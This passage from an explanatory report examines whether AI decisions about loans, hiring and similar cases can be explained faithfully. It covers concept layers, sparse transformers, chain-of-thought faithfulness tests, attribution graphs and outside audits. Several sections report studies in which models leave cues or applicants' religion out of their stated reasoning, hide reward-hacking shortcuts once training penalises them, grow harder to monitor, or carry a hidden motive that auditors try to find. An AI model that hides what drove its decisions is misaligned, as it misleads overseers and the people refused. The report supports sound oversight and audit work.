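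Rounding every concept to yes or no closes most of this channel but usually lowers accuracy. An auditor can also correct a concept by hand and check whether the result changes in line with the weights. Without such a test, the auditor can't confirm that the number means what the concept's name says.

Leonelli proposes a comparable division for decisions based on documents, such as applications for benefits. A language model would extract facts from the text, and a Bayesian network, a diagram in which experts specify how facts depend on each other, would draw the conclusion. An applicant could then contest a single fact or dependency. The design is untested, and Leonelli calls the translation from text into the network's variables its most uncertain part. If the language model misreads part-time work as unemployment, the network will draw a valid inference from a false fact, but the applicant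 could see that fact in the record and correct it.

### Language models with built-in concepts

Language models can now have concept layers too. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) built concept bottlenecks into models that classify texts, for example into positive and negative reviews, and these models matched or sometimes beat ordinary ones. Another language model supplied the concepts, and software labelled the training texts. This avoids the expense of human labelling, but it makes the concept names only as reliable as the software.

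Writing text is harder, because a short list of concepts can't determine the next word. The text-generating version of their model, based on a network with eight billion weights, therefore has a second channel without named concepts. The team trained the model to keep the named concepts out of that channel so that a reader can rely on the labels, but the channel still carries the rest of the information unlabelled.

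The American start-up Guide Labs went further in February 2026 with Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion weights trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Before choosing each token, the model represents the text as a sum of about 33,000 concepts that people defined, about 100,000 that it found during training, and a remainder. Because the last step only adds these parts together, the company can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to a token. Guide Labs reports that concepts account for more than 84 per cent of the contribution and that the model performs about as well as others trained on two to seven times as much data.

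These are the most practical results so far, since the model is large enough for useful work and the reported drawbacks are small. But only the final sum of concept contributions is readable. An ordinary opaque network decides which concepts are active, and nobody defined most of the concepts beforehand. If the model writes "refuse" and the largest contribution comes from a concept labelled "financial risk", an official still doesn't know which line in the file activated it, or whether the label fits. Leakage is possible here for the same reason as in the knee X-rays.

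### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a model's computation itself readable. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every unit is connected to thousands of others. The researchers forced most weights to be exactly zero during training, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in their sparsest models. Each unit then has few connections, so a person has a better chance of following them.

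They trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks. In one, the model must close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The researchers could trace the whole calculation:

- In the first layer, one unit responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones.
- In a later layer, attention uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text.
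- The model then outputs the matching mark.

The model still completed the task with only these few connections active, and it failed when they were cut. An outsider can repeat both tests, so tracing the output to these connections gives an auditable reason for it, at least for an expert. Among models with similar overall performance, the parts responsible for a task were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary ones.

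The researchers also used their account to predict when a model would make mistakes. The model worked out how deeply brackets were nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so they expected a long stretch of additional text to dilute the average and cause errors, and it did. This is stronger evidence than a plausible story about the network, because the prediction could have failed.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models with the same abilities. They also report difficulty keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while current language models have many billions. Matching quotation marks is much simpler than judging a benefit claim, and even for some slightly harder tasks the team could explain only part of the calculation.

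In early experiments, they also trained links that translate between a sparse model and an ordinary one, so that the readable model could help explain the one people use. The sparse model would then be a substitute for another model, so Rudin's first objection would apply wherever the two differ.

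## Reasons that language models state in words

A language model can write its own explanation, so a bank that uses one needs neither LIME nor a points sheet to produce a refusal letter. The model reads the applicant's file and writes, for example, "I recommend refusal because the debts are too high for this income." That sentence is easy to understand and specific to the case. But it comes from the same opaque network as the recommendation, and someone still has to check whether the debts led to the refusal.

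### Before the answer and after it

A chain of thought is the text that a model writes before its answer. Language models produce text one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text so far, so the chain of thought can affect the answer. For example, if the model writes "debt payments €1,400, income €3,000, ratio 47 per cent", it can use the 47 per cent in its decision. But the model may also ignore what it has written or rely on factors that it hasn't written down.

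An explanation requested after an answer can't have caused that answer. If a loan officer asks the model why it recommended refusal, the model generates text that fits the file and its earlier answer. Intermediate results from the first calculation may influence this text, but the model's design doesn't ensure that the text describes them. For example, a model asked how it added two numbers may describe the method taught in school even though its network added them another way.

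Fluent text is weak evidence of faithfulness because a model can learn to write it without learning to report its own workings. Developers train models on human writing, which contains many plausible refusal letters, and then reward answers that people rate highly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper, argues that when ordinary models are prompted to think aloud, training pushes their reasoning to look helpful and harmless, just as it does everything else they write. The paper contrasts them with reasoning models, which developers specifically train to work through problems in writing.

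Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, had five models explain decisions about job applicants, patients, borrowers and defendants. The prompt stated each decision, and the model only had to justify it. Veldanda then asked the same model to justify the opposite decision on the same facts, and it did so in nearly every case. None of these justifications could be a faithful account of how the model reached a decision, because the prompt had supplied the decision.

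### Planting a cue

Researchers can test stated reasons only if they know something that influenced the answer, so they plant it themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, follows the usual steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It receives the same question with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the answer changes to C, the cue counts as having influenced it.
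4. Another model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges the cue.

The result is a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the cue / all influenced answers

If the cue changes 100 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 25 of them, the rate is 25 per cent. The other 75 explanations omit the cue even though it changed the answer. A high rate proves less than a low one, because a model that always mentions the cue may still omit influences that researchers did not insert.

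Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, with GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model. In one version, they gave the models several solved examples in which the correct option was always (A), and the models then chose (A) more often on new questions. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy across 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' written reasoning changed to support the biased answers. For example, one question was whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". A model's explanation would normally describe this as part of football, but after the biased examples it attributed the phrase to another sport. The team read 426 explanations of biased answers and found that only one mentioned the bias.

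In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of cue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25 per cent of the answers that the cue had influenced, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so a reader could not assume that a more detailed explanation was more honest.

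Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights and found disclosure rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. The rates also depended on how the reasoning was judged. Qwen3.5-27B scored 98.9 per cent when software first searched for keywords such as "professor" and other models judged only the unclear cases. It scored 68.3 per cent when a single model judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. A supplier's disclosure rate is therefore of little use to a buyer who does not know which cues were used and what counted as disclosure.

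Models acknowledged some influences much more often than others. They acknowledged an answer key obtained through unauthorised access 79.4 per cent of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9 per cent of the time, and a claim that the model itself had previously chosen the cued option 35.5 per cent of the time. A bank manager's note that an applicant "seems unreliable" is more like the professor's opinion than the answer key.

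The text a customer sees may reveal even less. Using a rough keyword count, Young found an acknowledgment in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. If a bank bases its letters on the final answer, the letters may leave out an influence that appears in the chain of thought.

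### Cues that arrive in a file

In the classic test, the cue is in the user's message. In a lending or recruitment system, it is more likely to be in a retrieved document. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference matters with 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion weights. Each model advised a person on a question such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. A cue in either the person's message or a document returned by a software tool revealed the person's political or other preferences. The cue either stated the preference outright or implied it through emails, notes or browsing history.

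The team counted a disclosure only if the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. Merely mentioning the preference was not enough. They also calculated how often the model adopted a preference silently:

silent adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − disclosure rate)

If half of all answers follow the cue and 40 per cent of those disclose it, then 30 per cent of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the cue without disclosing it.

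All 15 models disclosed less when the cue came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference. Telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning didn't reliably close the gap.

Some of the answers that didn't mention the preference may have matched it by coincidence, since each question had just two sides and only 43 to 58 per cent of answers followed the cue. In that case there was nothing to disclose. But coincidence doesn't easily explain why the same words led to fewer disclosures when they appeared in a document.

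Comparable figures for the leading commercial models are hard to find. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found in November that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

### The same debts, read two ways

The most relevant evidence comes from decisions about people. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven models decide on job interviews, loans and university places. Another model proposed characteristics that might affect the decisions and wrote two versions of each application that differed in one characteristic. The researchers counted how many applicants succeeded only in the first version and how many only in the second. They reported a hidden influence if the two counts differed by more than chance would explain and the model cited the characteristic in no more than 30 per cent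 of the cases where its decision changed.

Claude Sonnet 4 refused one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the refusal but as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval, and it mentioned religion in neither. Across 2,500 such pairs, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 90 loans. It cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed.

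The ratio alone doesn't explain the refusal, because the model accepted the same ratio in the other file. The explanation justifies the decision but leaves out what made the difference. An applicant who received the refusal would find nothing wrong with it, since the ratio is correct and a high ratio is a sensible ground for refusing a loan.

Five of the seven models favoured women in hiring without citing gender, and five favoured applicants with names associated with Black Americans. Most effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points. Some models also approved more loans for applicants who wrote formally or showed better English. The direction of the effects is less certain than their existence, because changing a name can also change other signals, such as social class. The loan files were artificial, and newer models have replaced most of those tested.

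To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants without revealing it, and the method detected 34 of 40 such biases. Searching the reasoning for prejudiced remarks would work less well. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured bias separately in the reasoning and the answers of five models and found that the correlation between the two was mostly below 0.6.

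### Unequal explanations

Two people who receive the same decision may receive explanations of different quality. Veldanda's study tested for this with 80 scenarios, 20 each from hiring, medical triage, credit and criminal justice. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in the person's name or another sign of gender, ethnicity, age or religion. The five models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS 120B, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. Each model explained both versions of every scenario, which gave 400 pairs of explanations. The study compared them on eight measures, including length, number of distinct reasons, tone, hedging and reading level.

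For each measure m, Veldanda took the absolute difference between the two explanations and divided its mean by its standard deviation:

Δ = |m(explanation A) − m(explanation B)|

d = mean of Δ / standard deviation of Δ

The values of d ranged from 0.46 for length to 0.86 for reading level, which Veldanda describes as small to large disparities between groups. These values don't support that conclusion, because an absolute difference is never negative, so any variation in wording produces a positive d even if neither group does better overall. If the differences were random and followed a bell curve centred on zero, d would be about 1.3.

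The signed differences are more informative because random variation cancels out. Of 25 comparisons, only four were statistically significant:

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 17.3 more words |
| Women compared with men | 1.25 more distinct reasons |
| Muslims compared with Christians | 1.55 fewer distinct reasons |
| Muslims compared with Christians | Reading level 0.58 school grades higher |

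The finding on religion rests on eight scenarios, and one or two of the 25 comparisons would probably look significant by chance. It would matter if it held up, because an applicant who receives fewer reasons has less to contest.

The study shows that changing a name can change an explanation a great deal. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for another in the same situation. Its explanations differed in length by 74 words on average, compared with 12.6 for Llama. Part of this may be technical, since Veldanda capped each response at 512 tokens and removed any chain of thought, which could have left little room for the explanation. Instructions to ignore personal characteristics, or to treat everyone equally, didn't significantly reduce the differences in length or tone. A lender could avoid these differences by having the model fill in a fixed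 form with the same number of reasons for every applicant, although that wouldn't make the reasons true.

### What training does to written reasoning

Penalising a model for objectionable content in its written reasoning can make that reasoning a less complete record of what the model did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident. A penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task as intended, also reached the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts discussed openly in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

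An employer could cause the same problem by asking a supplier to train a recruitment model never to mention religion or pregnancy. The easiest way for the model to avoid the training penalty might be to leave them out of its stated reasoning but still use them in its decisions, so an auditor would lose a warning sign.

Training can lead a model to act on reasons it does not state, even without such a penalty. In the 2025 Anthropic study, researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers indicated by a cue. The models learned to exploit the cue almost every time, but in most test settings they mentioned it in less than 2 per cent of cases.

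Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out the steps. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that this ability improves as a model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in real text. Developers try to lower it in the first stage of training because doing so makes the model better at almost everything, so this side effect is hard to avoid. Some changes to the network's design had a similar effect. Later training stages can also make models better at controlling what their chain of thought contains. The team calls both abilities imperfect indicators but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

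Language models can do some of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), researchers gave models meaningless filler text in place of reasoning, which raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 on one task from 45.8 to 57 per cent. Each extra token gives the network another round of calculation, even when the token contains no information about the problem. A reader of the filler text would learn nothing about how the model reached its answer.

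OpenAI states in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that the model's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. In December, the UK AI Security Institute similarly concluded in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that written reasoning in general is becoming a weaker basis for oversight.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

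Defenders of written reasoning reply that the cue test is too easy, because a model can follow a note that says "the answer is C" without working anything out, and then write about something else. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that this changes when the task is too hard to do without intermediate steps. If the cue were a long calculation whose result gave the correct letter, the model would have to write out the calculation, and a reader would see it. *Where does hint following and concealment arise* reports the same effect in a replication with eleven models.

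*Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI researchers, found that monitors detect more misbehaviour when they can read a model's reasoning than when they see only its actions. Longer chains of thought usually made misbehaviour easier to detect. Even incomplete reasoning can help an investigator, because one incriminating sentence may be enough to start an inquiry. But a refused applicant needs the letter to state the reason that decided the outcome.

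The reply is convincing for long tasks, such as finding a fault in a large program, although fewer tasks need written steps as models improve. It is much less convincing for an ordinary loan or hiring decision. The small neural network at the start of this report decided on a loan with two units and no words. A language model that has read a loan file or a CV can also give a yes or no immediately, so it may not need any reasoning it writes first.

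A bank can test whether its model uses the chain of thought it writes. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, and found that the effect on the answers varied greatly from task to task. The bank could change "ratio 47 per cent" to "ratio 27 per cent" in the chain of thought and let the model continue from there. If the model still recommends refusal in nearly every case, the written ratio probably has little influence on its decisions.

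Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to reach an answer, the text may be incomplete, as Arcuschin and colleagues point out. Suppose a model has to work out what a household can afford from three years of bank statements. It will probably write down the sums, and an auditor can check them. But the last step, from "€310 left each month" to "refuse", needs no more calculation, so an applicant's name or religion could affect it without appearing in the text.

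## Reading reasons from inside a neural network

If an applicant's religion affects a refusal without appearing in the model's written reasoning, it must still have affected the numbers the network computed. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such effects. With full access to a network, they try to work out which internal steps produced an answer.

### Concepts as directions

When a language model reads a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Activations are hard to read because a single number often reflects several unrelated concepts instead of just one, such as debt or religion. Researchers think this happens partly because models represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, which they call superposition. A concept then corresponds to a direction, meaning a pattern across the whole list.

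Suppose an activation has only two numbers but must represent three concepts: debt in the direction (1, 0), pregnancy in the direction (−0.5, 0.87) and religion in the direction (−0.5, −0.87). If a file mentions only debt, with a strength of 2, the activation is (2, 0). We can measure a concept by multiplying the activation by the concept's direction, number by number, adding the results and counting a negative total as zero. This correctly gives 2 for debt and 0 for the others. If debt and pregnancy are both present with a strength of 1, each measures only about 0.5. If all three are present with a strength of 1, they cancel out and all three measure 0. Superposition therefore works well only if few concepts are present at once.

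A sparse autoencoder makes use of this. It is a second network that learns to copy activations through a much larger set of units, of which only a few should be active at a time. In a simple version, it computes

a = max(0, Wx + b) and x̂ = Va

and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

Here x is the original activation, x̂ is the copy, and a lists how active each new unit is. Each column of V is one unit's direction. The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them.

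Researchers then look at the texts that activate a unit most strongly and give the unit a label, such as "Texas". They call these units "features", but "concept units" is clearer here because "feature" can also mean an input, such as income. Anthropic's researchers extracted concept units from a tiny one-layer model in 2023 and from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024.

### Switching a concept off

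If a unit labelled "religion" is active while a model processes a loan application, the model has probably encoded the applicant's religion, but may not have used it to produce the output. To find out, researchers change the unit's activity and see whether the output changes.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". Units for Texas were active while it produced this answer, although the prompt never mentioned Texas. When the researchers suppressed these units and activated the ones for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

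Such experiments can also mislead, because disabling a unit can change a model's output even if the unit doesn't explain why the model gave one answer rather than another. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 of a small model's own units that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random units had almost no effect. But giving the selected units the values they had for other capital cities also changed almost nothing. Their values were nearly the same for every question, so they could hardly have determined which capital the model chose.

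### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph connects concept units into a chain that leads from the words of a prompt to one token of the answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one as follows:

1. They train a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but imitates what a layer computes from its input instead of copying an activation. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million concept units.
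2. For a single prompt, they replace many of the model's own units with these concept units. They add "error nodes" to make up the difference between the two.
3. They calculate how much each active unit contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activity by the weight of the connection between them.
4. They remove the weakest units and connections, and group units with similar meanings by hand.
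5. They test the result by changing the activity of these groups in the original model.

They need the last step because the substitute could reach the same answer in a different way.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues found two routes that work in parallel. One route estimates the sum. Units for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a unit for a sum near 92. The other route finds the last digit. Units for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a unit for a sum ending in 5. Together the routes give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

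The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same two routes. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain addition by imitating written explanations but learned to add by a separate process.

The schoolbook method is a good justification because it proves that 95 is correct, but it is at best partly right as an account of what the model did. The model combined the 6 and the 9, but the graph shows no carried 1. The graph is incomplete, so it doesn't rule out something like carrying elsewhere in the network.

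The evidence for the last-digit route is stronger because the model also uses it in other contexts. The same unit for 6 and 9 was active when the model completed a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year 1995. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995, so the last digit is again 5. When the researchers replaced this unit with the one for 9 and 9, the year changed to 1998.

Another of their examples is closer to a decision about a person. The prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asks which other symptom to check for. The model suggests visual disturbances. In the graph, her pregnancy and high blood pressure do the most to activate units for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication that the prompt doesn't name, and those units lead to the answer. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead suggested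 asking about reduced appetite, a symptom that fits a gallbladder problem.

This comes close to an auditable reason, because it concerns one case and anyone with the right access could repeat the test. But the researchers chose a textbook case. In a less clear case, about a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, they couldn't tell whether the model was weighing two heart conditions against each other.

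### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases and say even these show only a small fraction of what the model does.

Ameisen and colleagues measured the gaps in a smaller research model with 18 layers. Without error nodes, their largest substitute chose the same next token as the original on only 50 per cent of the test prompts, a set that excluded easy ones. With error nodes, the output matches exactly, but nobody can interpret them. On average, 61 per cent of the influence on the output traced to the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes. Removing minor units to make a graph readable typically loses about another fifth of what the graph explains. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), notes that removing the error nodes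 from such circuits severely disrupts the model, so they contain more than noise.

This matters most to someone who suspects discrimination. If a graph shows that the applicant's debts led to "refuse" but leaves 39 per cent of the influence unexplained, religion could still have played a part.

The original graphs also don't explain how the model directs its attention. When asked what year the Second World War ended, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that the model had marked B as correct, but not how it had recognised the right year. In July 2025 Anthropic published a method for adding attention to the graphs in its research series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The method allowed analyses that were previously impossible but left many questions open.

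Reading these graphs is also slow. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person usually understands a graph within one or two hours, and testing can take longer. Each graph explains a single token. German legislators expect people to contest about 20,000 credit scores each year. If a language model had produced those scores, reading one graph per case would take 20,000 to 40,000 hours, and many of the graphs would probably explain little.

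Automation removes most of the tedious work. In *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), software groups the units and language models write the labels, though researchers still choose the number of groups. Another model then uses each label to predict how its group behaves, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual behaviour. On questions like the one about Dallas, automatic labels for what activates a group scored 0.77 on average, compared with 0.78 for labels written by people. For a group's effect on the output, automatic labels scored 0.81 and human labels 0.65. Better labels don't help with the error nodes, which have no readable content to label.

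### Activations translated into words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for turning activations directly into text. One copy of a language model describes an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The trained systems recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

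The method has already helped researchers find a fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They could inspect the data directly, so their finding didn't depend on the descriptions being accurate.

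The descriptions also contain invented details. One quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which weren't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training tests the wrong thing, because a description can identify an activation without being true. Similarly, a receptionist looking for "the woman in the red coat" may find the right person even if the coat is orange. This is a strong objection to relying on any single sentence of a description, but a weaker objection to using the descriptions as leads.

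Others have tried to reduce the invented details. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased during standard training, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. Chen's alternative training method limits the increase. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced false claims and extended the autoencoders to use activations from several layers and tokens. They found that long training can make the descriptions less useful for some auditing tasks.

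### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a complete and readable account of a network's behaviour may not be the only one that fits. A circuit is a part of a network that can produce a particular behaviour by itself. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests single out one circuit and one interpretation of it, a property they call identifiability.

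The researchers trained a tiny network, with two inner layers of three units each, to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to calculate this. The network could check that at least one input is 1 and then that they are not both 1. It could also check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", and accept either. Both methods give the right output in all four possible cases, but they use different intermediate steps.

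The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that performed the task perfectly, and each had on average 536 interpretations that matched its activity. When they increased the size of the inner layers from two to five units, the median number of such explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't resolve this ambiguity.

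Méloux and colleagues suggest that, in practice, several explanations may be acceptable if each predicts the model's behaviour and helps people to control it. They acknowledge that large models might behave differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that the problem persisted in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, but that the different circuits carried out the same function. When circuits are equivalent in this way, an applicant has no reason to care which one processed the debts.

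This reply works only if the explanations agree on what mattered in the input. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether two competent analysts would describe a circuit the same way in the technical documentation that the AI Act requires. Mahale applied 15,840 combinations of defensible settings to GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a single task about names in sentences, and 7,561 of them produced a statement. Two randomly chosen statements differed 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement located the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the second most common in the late layers.

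Mahale also derived statements for an affected person, such as an applicant, who could ignore a dispute about layers. These statements focus on the part of the input that mattered. Even the simplest version, with only two possible statements, differed in 39.5 per cent of pairs, where the most one could expect is about 50 per cent. The circuits also got different examples right, so they were not equivalent. These results come from one small model and one task, so they don't establish how often this happens elsewhere, but they show that the practical reply can fail.

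Yavuz found a similar problem in three newer models, using two-step questions such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through its hero, Simba, to the villain, Scar. Changing 12 units could make a model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar". In 17 of the 28 questions where such a change worked, two groups with no units in common were each enough to change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only slightly preferred the correct answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirming. If it also holds for models that decide on loans, a single circuit would be hardest to find for borderline applicants, who often have the most reason to ask why they were refused.

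### A million bits and 200 words

Even a better method also couldn't fully describe an arbitrary model in a short text. A model with 20 yes-or-no features can receive 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different applications. If it could approve or refuse each one independently, a full description would need one bit per application, about a million in total. Even if each word could be any of 65,536, a 200-word text would hold only 200 × 16 = 3,200 bits, enough to specify about 0.3 per cent of the decisions. Similarly, a few attributions can't show how a very complex model treats other people.

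But trained models are not arbitrary. A points sheet for the same 20 features needs only 20 weights and a threshold, or 210 bits at ten bits each. A neural network with 12,301 learned numbers of 16 bits each takes 196,816 bits, which is less than a fifth of a million but still about 60 times what the text can hold.

An applicant also doesn't need a description of the whole model. Stating which of the 20 features would have changed the decision on its own takes 20 bits, one per feature. Covering every pair would take another 190 bits, and all of this would fit in a short letter.

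These replies are convincing for a model with 20 features, but less so for a language model that reads a loan file of several pages. The number of possible changes to such a file is enormous, so someone has to decide which to report. Even long explanations leave things out. Natural language autoencoders write hundreds of tokens about a single activation and still miss 20 to 40 per cent of its variance, which could include whatever decided the case. A short reason can still be true, but it can't guarantee that nothing else affected the decision.

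### Whether an applicant could receive such an explanation today

None of these methods can yet produce the concise, intelligible and faithful explanation that European law requires for an affected person. Most applicants could not understand a full attribution graph. They could understand a simplified one, but it leaves out too much to rule out other causes. A description of an activation may be partly invented. A lender also cannot promise every applicant an explanation if the method works for only about a quarter of prompts.

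Regulators would face similar problems. Mahale proposes letting a provider file a statement about a circuit only if a large majority of defensible analyses support it. The most lenient threshold in the study was 80 per cent support, but the most common statement about GPT-2 reached only 41.1 per cent. The study tests what a hypothetical filing under the AI Act would need.

Developers use these methods in their own audits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company used text descriptions of activations when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. It also tested the method on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Automated auditors identified the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the descriptions, compared with less than 3 per cent without them. Even with the descriptions, the auditors failed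 most of the time. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2025 that an audit using attribution graphs also provides little reassurance when it finds nothing wrong, because the method may have missed the problem.

A positive finding is more useful. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes tools that outsiders can use to produce attribution graphs for popular models with downloadable weights. If a bank ran such a model on its own servers, its auditor might discover that units for religion contribute to "refuse". The auditor could then change the religion in a few hundred files and run the model again. If the decisions changed, the bank would have evidence of discrimination that doesn't depend on interpreting the graph.

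## How an outsider can check an explanation

The most direct way to test a stated reason is to change one detail in the applicant's file and run the model again. This works for both readable and opaque models, and an audit of a contested decision consists mostly of such tests. The hard part is usually getting the right model, the right file and permission to run the tests.

### Auditing one refusal

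Suppose a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of €40,000 and four recent credit enquiries, and writes: "We refused the loan because of your four enquiries. With one enquiry you would have got it. Your age played no part." The applicant doubts this, and a court appoints an auditor. The auditor examines only the application files that go into the bank's system and the scores that come out. The bank grants a loan for any score of 5 or more.

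The auditor first recovers the version of the model used that day and the exact input it received. The log alone may be enough to disprove part of the letter. If it records two enquiries, the bank described a different file from the one it used.

Next, the auditor runs the recorded file through the recorded version of the model. The score should again be −4. If it isn't, the bank's records don't account for the decision. The version may be wrong, an input may be missing, or an employee may have changed the result afterwards. The stated reason could still be true, but nobody can test it until the auditor has found the cause of the mismatch. A matching score doesn't support the stated reason, because the model would return −4 whatever reason the bank had given.

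Third, the auditor makes the change that should matter, setting the enquiries to one and leaving everything else alone. One run is enough to test the bank's claim, which is true if the score is 6 and false if it is 4. The auditor can also try two enquiries, which gives a score of 3 and confirms that the applicant needed to get down to one.

The auditor then makes changes that should not matter, such as raising the applicant's age from 29 to 45. If the score moves from −4 to −3, age played a part, even though the bank would still have refused. If it stays at −4, the result is consistent with the claim that age played no part. Age could still have an effect through other fields, such as the length of the credit history, so the auditor should change those too, separately and together, because two items can each hide the other's effect, as the two default records did under the strict model.

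Finally, the auditor compares similar cases. Suppose the log contains 200 applicants with incomes near €40,000 and three to five enquiries, and the bank approved 60 of them. Those approvals would refute a general claim such as "we refuse everyone with more than two enquiries", but not the statement about this applicant, since the 60 may differ in other ways. The auditor would then have a reason to look for what the 60 have in common. The auditor can also run all 200 files again to check that the bank handed over the model it actually uses. If the results differ from the log in 15 cases, it may have handed over a different one.

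### Why a case may be impossible to rerun

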